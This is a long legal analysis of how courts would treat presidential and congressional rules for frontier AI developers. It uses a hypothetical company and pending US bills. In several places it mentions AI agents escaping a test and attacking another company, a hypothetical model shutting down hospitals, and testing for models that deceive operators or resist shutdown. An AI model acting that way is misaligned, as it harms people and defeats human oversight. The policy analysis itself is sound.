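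Charging for licences would add to the legal risk. If Commerce charged $5 million per application to pay for its reviewers, Larkfield could argue that the president was raising revenue without Congress, an issue close to the one in the tariff case. Arnold & Porter expects challengers to make this kind of argument against fees that agencies impose under general powers to regulate. Even a lawful fee would normally go to the Treasury, and Commerce could spend the money only if Congress allowed it.

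A president could still claim the authority directly from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the powers of the office, though Black and Jackson both rejected the idea that Article II lets a president run private industry whenever the country needs something. Jackson wrote that the Constitution did not seem to make the commander in chief of the army and navy also commander in chief of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

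### How far would courts defer on national security?

Government lawyers would have a serious reply to much of this. Judges know very little about cyberweapons or pathogens, cannot easily check classified evidence and do not want to be responsible for an attack that the president tried to prevent. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a review board reconsider the merits of a security clearance denial, and observed that courts are traditionally reluctant to interfere in military and national security affairs unless Congress has provided otherwise. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld restrictions on travel from several countries and declined to examine closely whether they would make the United States safer.

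In the travel case, though, a statute plainly let the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose entry he found harmful. The Court deferred to his judgment about the danger after finding that he had this power. A judge in Larkfield's case would probably accept the president's word that models trained with more than 10^26 operations can help with biological weapons, but would still ask which law lets him require a licence to train one.

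Courts sometimes defer to presidents even further. In February 1981 President Reagan suspended Americans' legal claims against Iran to carry out President Carter's deal to end the hostage crisis. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court upheld the suspension even though it found that IEEPA did not authorize it, because Congress had long accepted similar settlements with foreign governments. The majority in the tariff case called the decision "exceedingly narrow". An AI order might be closer to that case if it were part of an agreement with China to limit training, but presidents have no comparable history of settling such matters by controlling what American companies do at home.

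The president's own powers are also stronger in a real emergency. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman because Congress had prescribed procedures for the crisis and Truman hadn't used them. Without such procedures, Clark wrote, the president's power to act would depend on how grave the situation was. Suppose Larkfield's model escaped and began shutting down hospitals, and the president ordered the company to disconnect its cluster for two days. Few judges would stop him while the attack continued. An order making every developer apply for a licence for years to come is much harder to justify as an emergency measure, because Congress has time to consider licensing.

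A president who loses in court under one broad statute can also turn to another. After the ruling, Trump proclaimed new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days and which no earlier president had used for tariffs. Opponents had to start again in court. LawAI's survey of powers that might apply to AI includes some unlikely statutes, such as the Atomic Energy Act and a section of the Communications Act of 1934 on wartime and emergency control of communications. A president might lose under each of them and still control the industry for months at a time while the cases went on.

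### Obeying an order does not make it lawful

Many companies would comply. The reporting order might take Larkfield's lawyers a few days, and it would be foolish to fight the government over that. The testing order is more expensive. If the new model would bring in $1 million a day, waiting two months would cost $60 million. But Larkfield might still prefer to wait, especially if it hoped to sell to federal agencies or worried about getting a letter like the Fable 5 directive. As Jackson noted, presidents can often use political influence to get what they have no constitutional power to command.

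Compliance with a president's order does not prove that the order is lawful. Importers paid more than $200 billion in tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review, before the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA had not authorized them, and the government had to set up a refund programme. Similarly, when Truman's lawyers pointed to earlier presidents who had seized businesses without authority from Congress, Black answered that even if they had, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make the laws. Developers apparently cooperated with Biden's reporting requirement, and no lawsuit over it had been filed when LawAI wrote its memorandum, but their cooperation does not show how a court would have ruled.

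Companies cannot give an agency new powers by agreeing to what it wants. If Larkfield promised Commerce in a contract to delay a release, a court might enforce the contract against Larkfield, but the contract would not let Commerce impose the same delay on a competitor that had not signed it.

Larkfield would have good reasons to sue early, because a court could not make up for a two-month delay in a market where competitors release new models constantly. An importer can get its money back, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow claims for money damages. The Supreme Court decided the steel seizure case quickly for a similar reason, since the companies' losses would be difficult or impossible to measure. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction against the government generally protects only the people who sued, so developers that stayed out of Larkfield's case might not benefit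 from an early win. A court might still be able to set aside a Commerce rule for everybody, because *CASA* left that question open.

The government can also try to avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order once somebody challenges it. This failed in *West Virginia*. The EPA said it would not enforce its 2015 plan, but the Court decided the case because the government still defended its power and had not promised to avoid imposing similar limits. Legion LegalTech can make the same argument about the Fable 5 directive, since Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls.

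Commerce might try to avoid needing statutory authority by calling its requirements guidance. Suppose it publishes a document saying that developers "should" seek its approval before any run above 10^26 operations. Like an FTC policy statement, the document would not have the force of law, so Larkfield would break no federal law by ignoring it. The guidance could still affect Larkfield indirectly, for instance if a customer wrote it into a contract. If Commerce began punishing companies that trained without approval, a court could treat the guidance as a binding rule, and Commerce would have to identify the statute that authorized it.

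## Constitutional limits that would bind Congress too

If Congress passed the reporting, testing and licensing orders as a statute, Commerce would no longer have to stretch the DPA or export control law to cover Larkfield's training run. The major questions doctrine would matter much less because Congress would have spoken clearly. Larkfield could still sue, because the Constitution limits what Congress itself can make a company say, show to inspectors or give up.

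Suppose the statute requires Larkfield to send Commerce a confidential report on its training run, publish a report on its safety measures, let a federal office test the finished model, and get a licence both before training and before release. The table gives a rough estimate of each requirement's legal risk.

| Limit | Confidential report | Public report | Mandatory test | Licence | Drafting choice that helps |
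|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment (speech) | Low for facts | Low to moderate for facts, high for opinions | Low | High for publishing a model's weights, lower for training | Ask for facts and existing documents; set clear licensing criteria and quick court review |
| Fourth Amendment (searches) | Low | Low | Moderate if officials enter or copy data | Moderate if the licence comes with inspections | Let the company object before punishing a refusal |
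| Fifth Amendment (property) | Low while officials keep the secrets | High for trade secrets | Moderate, because testers handle the weights | Moderate if a refusal follows expensive training | Allow redactions, and test on the developer's machines |
| Limits on delegation | Low | Low | Moderate if private testers decide | Moderate if the statute sets no standard | Name the dangers and leave final decisions to an agency |

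The commerce power should cover all four parts. Congress can regulate economic activity that, taken as a whole, substantially affects interstate commerce, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court applied this to marijuana that people grew at home for their own use. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices concluded that Congress cannot use the power to force people into a market, but Larkfield is already in one. A university training a large model purely for research would have a slightly better argument against coverage. Congress could address that by limiting the statute to runs that use chips or cloud services bought across state lines.

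### Reports and the right not to speak

The First Amendment restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. Whether a disclosure law survives often depends on how closely the judge examines it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for compelled speech. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.
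- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review is the easiest to pass. It covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", which must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe litigation costs.

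*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer* harder to rely on. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones opposed to abortion, to tell patients about state-funded services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is controversial, but said it was not questioning ordinary factual disclosures about commercial products. Companies have since used the case in disputes well outside politics. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have blocked cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about AI, so a law that made Larkfield post a government warning about human extinction would probably fail.

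xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is the closest there is to a test case for AI. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, such as who owns the data, roughly how much there is and whether it includes personal information. It has no size threshold, so Larkfield would have to post a summary before its release in September 2027. xAI argues that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets.

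In the latest ruling, on March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was inclined to think they would pass *Zauderer*, but applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough for an injunction.

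xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's own recent rulings on drug prices and climate. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the law remains in force.

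In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report pricing information to a state agency. It held that the reports are commercial speech and that the law survives intermediate scrutiny, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is more useful for predicting how an AI statute would fare, because the court treated California's rules differently depending on the kind of information they required. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because the court considered those disclosures factual commercial speech. The court found two other requirements likely unconstitutional. One was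 to report emissions by suppliers and customers, which the court considered too remote from the company's own business. The other was to assess the company's financial risks from climate change, which the court thought called for subjective and ideological judgments.

On this reasoning, Congress could probably make Larkfield publish how many operations its training run used and which tests it has carried out. A forecast of whether its model might contribute to a catastrophe looks more like the climate risk reports. The published risk assessment summaries that SB 53 requires fall in between. They concern Larkfield's own product, which favours the state, but estimating the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon takes a lot of judgment.

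Congress could reduce the risk by requiring developers to publish, in their own words, the assessments and test results they already have, rather than asking them for new opinions on the government's questions. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in 2024. It suggested that California could make social media companies disclose their existing moderation policies, but blocked a law that made them report on categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

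Evidence that disclosure works also helps a law survive a challenge. In the climate case, the court credited studies showing that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI reports, so Congress should hold hearings on how buyers, investors and officials would use the information. It should also put the riskier disclosures in separate provisions and state that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes one down. The district court must now decide whether California's supply-chain rule can be separated in this way.

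Requiring a confidential report is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than requiring a public one, but it is not exempt. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content, even though the assessments were for the state and not the public. Companies that had to report cluster sizes and security measures confidentially would not have to give an opinion of that kind, and this requirement is the least vulnerable of the four parts to a First Amendment lawsuit.

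Opinions differ on how strong these challenges are. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked even the reports on companies' own emissions, reasoning that information does not become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. If the Supreme Court agreed with him, courts might well strike down a requirement to report publicly on training runs.

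According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), 28 scholars and civil society groups joined a brief defending AB 2013. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that such laws let people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The purpose of informing citizens may not help in court, because informing voters looks less commercial than informing buyers.

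The case for requiring factual reports still seems stronger. Modern consumer and securities law depends on requiring companies to publish facts about their products and businesses, and few judges will want to subject all those requirements to strict scrutiny. But even a lawsuit that eventually fails can delay a law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out that even intermediate scrutiny gives companies a better basis for suing than the most lenient test.

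Larkfield might also choose a friendlier court than the Ninth Circuit, although its Texas cluster would not necessarily help. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, applied *Zauderer* in 2023 to a federal rule that required companies to explain why they bought back their own shares. It later struck down the rule for other reasons.

### Are code, weights and answers speech?

A company that challenges a ban or a licence under the First Amendment has to show that the law restricts speech and not just a product. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed.

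Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because people can't read them. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. A developer could reply that publishing weights lets researchers study a model, much as publishing code lets them study a program. That argument helps a company that publishes its weights far more than one like Larkfield, which keeps them secret and sells access.

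A model's answers look the most like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment usually protects them, because of the rights of the companies that design models and the users who ask questions and read the replies. Peter Salib argued the following year that they are not protected speech, since no human means to say what the model produces. The Supreme Court has not decided whether they are protected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be expressive, but Justice Barrett suggested that this might not be true if the company left those choices to an AI.

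Users' rights seem a stronger basis for a constitutional challenge, because a person can have a right to read a text whoever or whatever wrote it. Federal courts have already protected people who make things with AI, blocking California's and Hawaii's laws on election deepfakes because they might deter parody and satire (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

xAI has tried to extend this protection to developers. In its suit over Colorado's original AI Act, it argued that the law would force it to change expressive content, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. In July it challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures. The judge refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

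A mandatory test raises few First Amendment problems. If federal testers ask Larkfield's model for help with a pathogen and record its answers, they have not forced Larkfield to say anything or stopped it from speaking. The legal risk would rise if passing depended on the model's opinions, for instance on whether it was politically neutral. Congress can avoid this by listing the dangerous capabilities that testers may look for.

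### Would a licence be a prior restraint?

A prior restraint forbids speech before it happens, as when a film can't be shown until a censor approves it. Courts presume such rules are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a showing and prove that the film was unprotected.

The closest court case to a dispute over AI licensing came from export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt way to get a judge's decision. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case,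 but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not a precedent.

Danger can sometimes justify a restraint on publication. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the judge's decision.

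The constitutional risk to a licensing law therefore depends on which activity needs the licence. A requirement to get a licence before posting weights online is the most vulnerable, because posting them is a form of publication. If Larkfield needs a licence to sell access to its model, the government can compare that licence to the approval a company needs to sell a medical device, but a judge who thinks a model's answers are speech may not accept the comparison.

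The risk is lower for a licence to train, because the developer has nothing to publish yet. Larkfield might cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, and argue that an AI company needs computing power as a newspaper needs ink. But that tax singled out the press, while a rule for all training runs above 10^26 operations would apply to developers regardless of what they say.

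Congress could make any of these licences easier to defend by copying the safeguards from the film cases. The statute would list the dangers that justify a refusal, give officials perhaps 30 days to decide, let the company go ahead if they miss the deadline, and make the government prove its case promptly to a judge. Those terms would also weaken the licence, because a regulator that couldn't tell in 30 days whether a model was safe would have to let the company proceed or refuse on evidence that a court might reject.

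### Inspections and records

Ordinary reporting requirements raise few problems under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about the FTC's power to demand special reports, the Supreme Court held that an agency may require information from a corporation if the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. Companies also have no privilege against self-incrimination. Requirements for both kinds of report on training runs should easily survive a challenge, provided they don't cover bulk customer data. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have required Airbnb to hand over monthly data on its hosts.

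Surprise inspections are legally riskier. Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest records to any police officer who asked, and an operator who refused faced up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because operators had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before facing punishment.

Industries that the government has always regulated closely get less protection, but the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, even though cities have long licensed them. The government would therefore struggle to add AI, which has never had federal licensing.

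Suppose Commerce inspectors arrive at Larkfield's data centre and demand its training logs. Under *Patel*, the statute should let Larkfield take the demand to a judge or hearing officer before anyone fines it for refusing. In the meantime, Commerce could order Larkfield not to delete anything. The same procedure would work for a mandatory test, which needs access to the model, and for inspections under a licence. It would delay the government by a few days at most, and officials would not have to wait in an emergency, such as a model attacking hospitals.

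### Trade secrets

Publishing Larkfield's training methods might destroy much of their value. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the EPA safety data to get approval for its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

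The Court's answer depended on whether the law guaranteed secrecy when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 it did, so disclosing data submitted then could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose its data and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim. Even when there is a taking, the usual remedy is money, not an order blocking the law.

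A promise of confidentiality protects a reporting law from constitutional challenge now, because a company that keeps its secret has lost very little. But it also constrains a later Congress, which might have to compensate developers if it published what they had reported under the promise. If Congress wants to keep publication possible, the statute should specify from the start when officials may disclose information, for example to warn the public of an urgent danger.

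Requirements to publish reports are more open to a takings challenge. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The government could cite *Monsanto* to argue that a company accepts disclosure as a condition of selling a dangerous product. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply that reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special government benefit. A court would have to decide whether frontier models are more like the pesticides in *Monsanto* or ordinary goods such as raisins.

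xAI's takings claim has not got far. Judge Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had described its own only in general terms, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which made it harder to believe that nobody could comply without giving away secrets. xAI's best point may be that AB 2013 also covers systems released since 2022, whose developers had no warning. The Ninth Circuit rejected a takings claim in the Oregon drug-price case as well, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

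SB 53 mostly avoids the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets. LawAI calls this a safety valve, though one that may make the public reports less informative. Congress could preserve more of the reports' value by requiring developers to give Commerce an unredacted copy as well as publishing the redacted one.

A mandatory test puts the model's weights at risk, and they may be worth more than everything else Larkfield owns. If the testing office kept a copy and other agencies started using it, Larkfield could argue that the government had taken its product. The statute should therefore require officials to test the model on Larkfield's own machines where possible, and forbid them to use the model for anything else.

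A licensing requirement raises a different claim, for compensation. Suppose Larkfield spends $800 million on its run and Commerce then refuses to let it release the model. Courts weigh the size of the loss against what the company could reasonably have expected and the reason for the rule, and they seldom award money for a ban on something dangerous. Larkfield's claim would be weaker still if it started training after Congress had passed the licensing law. Congress could therefore apply the requirement only to new runs, but then existing models wouldn't need a licence.

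### What Congress can leave to others

Congress cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else, but it can let agencies fill in the details if the statute gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to meet, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers asked the Court to make the test stricter. Congress had told the FCC to collect from phone companies whatever was "sufficient" to subsidise service for groups such as rural customers and schools, and had not capped the amount. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3, finding that the statute made the general policy and its boundaries clear enough.

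A statute could therefore let Commerce set and update a compute threshold for models that might help kill large numbers of people, decide what reports must contain, and choose the tests. A statute that let Commerce refuse a licence whenever it saw fit would risk being struck down. Three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*, and Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote separately that giving power to independent agencies raises more serious concerns than giving it to officials whom the president controls. Congress would take less risk by choosing Commerce over a new independent commission.

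Private auditors are a harder case. Illinois's auditors will only report what they find, so they won't be regulating anyone. But if a federal law barred Larkfield from releasing a model until a private auditor had certified it, the auditor would have something close to a licensing power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of the industry.

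Private bodies can help run a federal programme if government officials keep control. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed a private non-profit company to manage phone subsidies and calculate how much money they need, because the FCC makes the final decisions.

Lower courts have found the line hard to draw in horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport, and two years later the Fifth Circuit rejected the law because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then let the FTC change the rules itself. In 2024 the same court accepted that fix but still objected to the authority's enforcement powers. The Supreme Court ordered the Fifth Circuit in 2025 to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. Justice Jackson has questioned whether a separate rule against delegating to private parties exists, so the Court may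 not agree on one soon.

A cautious Congress would have Commerce approve the auditors and write their standards. It would also let Larkfield appeal a bad result to Commerce, which would look at the evidence afresh and make the decision itself. The auditors proposed in the FRONTIER Act would need these safeguards too if their findings could stop a release. But Commerce would then need enough experts to disagree with an auditor, and a shortage of such experts in government is one of the main reasons for using private auditors.

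## What the bills in Congress would create

Several bills in Congress would put federal duties on frontier developers, though none had become law by early December 2026. Any such statute needs a trigger, so that companies can tell whether it covers them, and a way to update that trigger as technology changes. It has to name an agency, define a duty and give officials enough access to check compliance. It also has to specify who will see developers' secrets and how developers can challenge a decision in court. The penalty has to be large enough to matter to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and the agency needs money to hire people.

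The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in testing by the Energy Department. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies on disclosure, outside auditors and an emergency power to stop a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep a working off switch.

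| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies above certain levels of revenue and spending | Computing power worth over $100 million at cloud prices, and at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology |
| Updating the trigger | Energy proposes a change and Congress must approve it by joint resolution | Commerce can raise the thresholds but not lower them | Homeland Security revises the definitions every year |
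| Agency | Energy Department | Commerce Department, mostly through a new under secretary for AI security | Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA |
| Main duty | Take part in government testing | Publish reports, disclose incidents, follow a safety framework and hire auditors | Be able to shut the system down, and report incidents within 15 days |
| Access | Code, training data and weights on request | Auditors see unredacted records, and Commerce can see what the licensed auditors relied on | Subpoenas, sworn testimony and investigations |
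| Confidentiality | No specific clause | Companies can redact secrets, and licensed auditors' reports are exempt from freedom of information requests | Exempt from federal, state and local information requests |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for most violations, and $10 million a day or prison for defying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying a shutdown order |
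| Court review | No specific clause | A special procedure for emergency orders | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of an order |
| Money | None | Fees that cover only registration | None |

Some gaps in the Risk Evaluation Act matter less because existing law covers them. Larkfield could challenge the Energy Department under the Administrative Procedure Act even if the bill never mentions courts, and federal employees who leak trade secrets already risk prosecution. Funding is a bigger problem. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new money, so the department would have to pay for testing from its existing budget until Congress gave it more.

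### Compulsory testing by the Energy Department

If Congress had passed the Risk Evaluation Act soon after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, the Energy Department would have had 90 days to set up a testing programme. The Act would cover a company as soon as it takes steps to start a training run above 10^26 operations, so it would cover Larkfield by December 15, 2026.

Larkfield would have to take part in the programme and hand over any materials the department asked for, which could include the model's weights. The Act doesn't require a company to report a run when it begins, so the department might not hear about Larkfield's until the company contacted it about testing. Larkfield's engineers could use the untested model all summer, because the Act restricts only deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

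Larkfield could not lawfully release the model in September 2027 without taking part. Ignoring the Act for a year would cost it at least $365 million, which is 73% of its annual revenue if it earned $500 million a year. Going a year without New York's disclosure statement would cost it $365,000.

The testers would have to use attacks at least as good as those they expect in the real world. They would look for behaviour such as deceiving operators or resisting shutdown, and give Larkfield a formal report. But the Act sets no passing mark, so Larkfield could still release the model after an alarming report.

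The Act doesn't specify when a company has finished taking part, or how long a test may last. Larkfield could argue that it complies by enrolling and answering every request. The department could reply that a company hasn't taken part in a test until it is over. If a court agreed with the department, a long queue for tests could make this mandate work like a licence too. Larkfield could sue over unreasonable delay, but a lawsuit also takes time. The Act also leaves unclear whether the daily fine is civil or criminal and who would collect it.

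Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme partly to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The department would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In 2023 the two senators had proposed immediately creating a licensing system run by an independent body, so the 2025 bill scales back that proposal, or at least delays it.

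### How the FRONTIER Act would treat Larkfield

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. They split the 269-page draft into separate bills and introduced the one on frontier safety on July 23 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft allowed 15 days to report a critical safety incident, required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed auditor, and overrode state laws on model development for three years. The bill allows 72 hours to report an incident and requires licensed auditors only for the biggest companies, and its narrower override of state laws has no end date.

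Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose incidents. A developer would have more duties if it counted as "large", which means it had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For "very large" developers, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. If Larkfield's run costs $800 million, salaries and earlier experiments would probably take its spending past $1 billion, but it would be far from the "very large" tier.

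A new large developer has 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register with Commerce. If the Act were already fully in force and Larkfield qualified as large on the day it started training, its deadline would be March 15, 2027. Its training run would take about 87 days, so it could finish three days before the deadline.

Commerce would set minimum requirements for the framework, but Larkfield would choose its own risk thresholds. Each year an auditor would check only whether Larkfield had followed the framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation notes that the auditor would not need a licence. The groups that signed a September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, want the government to set the safety standards itself.

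The Act is stricter about incidents. Developers would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody got hurt, which the state laws don't require. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by July 23 at the latest, three days after tracing it to its own agents. But the Act does not define loss of control, so if the FTC chairman is right that the agents in this summer's incidents were following instructions, a developer could argue that it never lost control of them.

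While Larkfield's engineers used the model over the summer, the company would normally send Commerce a quarterly summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. At release it would publish the results of its risk assessments, with redactions. It would not need government approval at any stage or have to let government testers see the model.

### Licensed auditors and emergency orders

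A very large developer would have to hire an independent auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the auditor would report on whether the developer is managing catastrophic risk well enough, including risk from models that only its own staff use. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might cure several cancers could therefore justify a greater risk than one that writes advertisements, though it is unclear how an auditor would weigh such benefits against the risk.

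The auditors could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do, and the auditor another seven to give an opinion on the plan. If an auditor decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then order the company to stop developing, releasing or internally using the model. The same power would cover Larkfield, which has no licensed auditor. Suppose the secretary served Larkfield with a provisional order on July 1, 2027, and Larkfield asked for a hearing a week later. The department would have to decide by August 7, and the order would lapse on August 14 unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against the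 order before it became final, so Larkfield might have to stop for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act would still give better protection than Anthropic had under the Fable 5 letter. The secretary would have to explain the basis for an order, state what would end it and tell Congress within three days.

The Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still send another Fable 5 letter if it cited a lesser danger, such as a foreign intelligence service using the model, because the clause would not apply. The president would then face tighter limits in a grave emergency than in an ordinary dispute over export controls.

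The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the sponsors meant this to cover existing laws, and names those of California, New York and Illinois. A state might still argue that a law it passed in 2025 isn't new. The override would take effect at once, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If Congress passed the bill as introduced, Larkfield could go most of that year with no enforceable duty to have a framework.

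Trahan's rewrite would let states keep stricter laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise.

### Off switches, a ban and Warner's testing bills

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to cut off users and shut down its system. Homeland Security could order it to do so after deciding that a "covered incident" had happened, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or unintentionally killing at least 10 people. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

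Incidents during "structured testing" don't count. That exception makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a sealed test environment, but OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the exception covered the attack. The government would answer that the test ended when the agents got out. Congress would do better to settle the question in the text.

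The Act also covers only companies that sell access to the technology and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If Larkfield's existing revenue came from much smaller models, the Act would not cover the company until 2028 at the earliest, months after its engineers started using the new model.

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. If "advanced" covers a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, Larkfield could not start in December.

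Much would depend on how the bills define superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quoted a summary of the planned bill that included systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Crowell & Moring lists narrower criteria, among them speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. If meeting one criterion were enough, some existing models would arguably qualify, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has a stricter definition, under which a system must work independently for long periods, match people at most tasks, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that escape human control.

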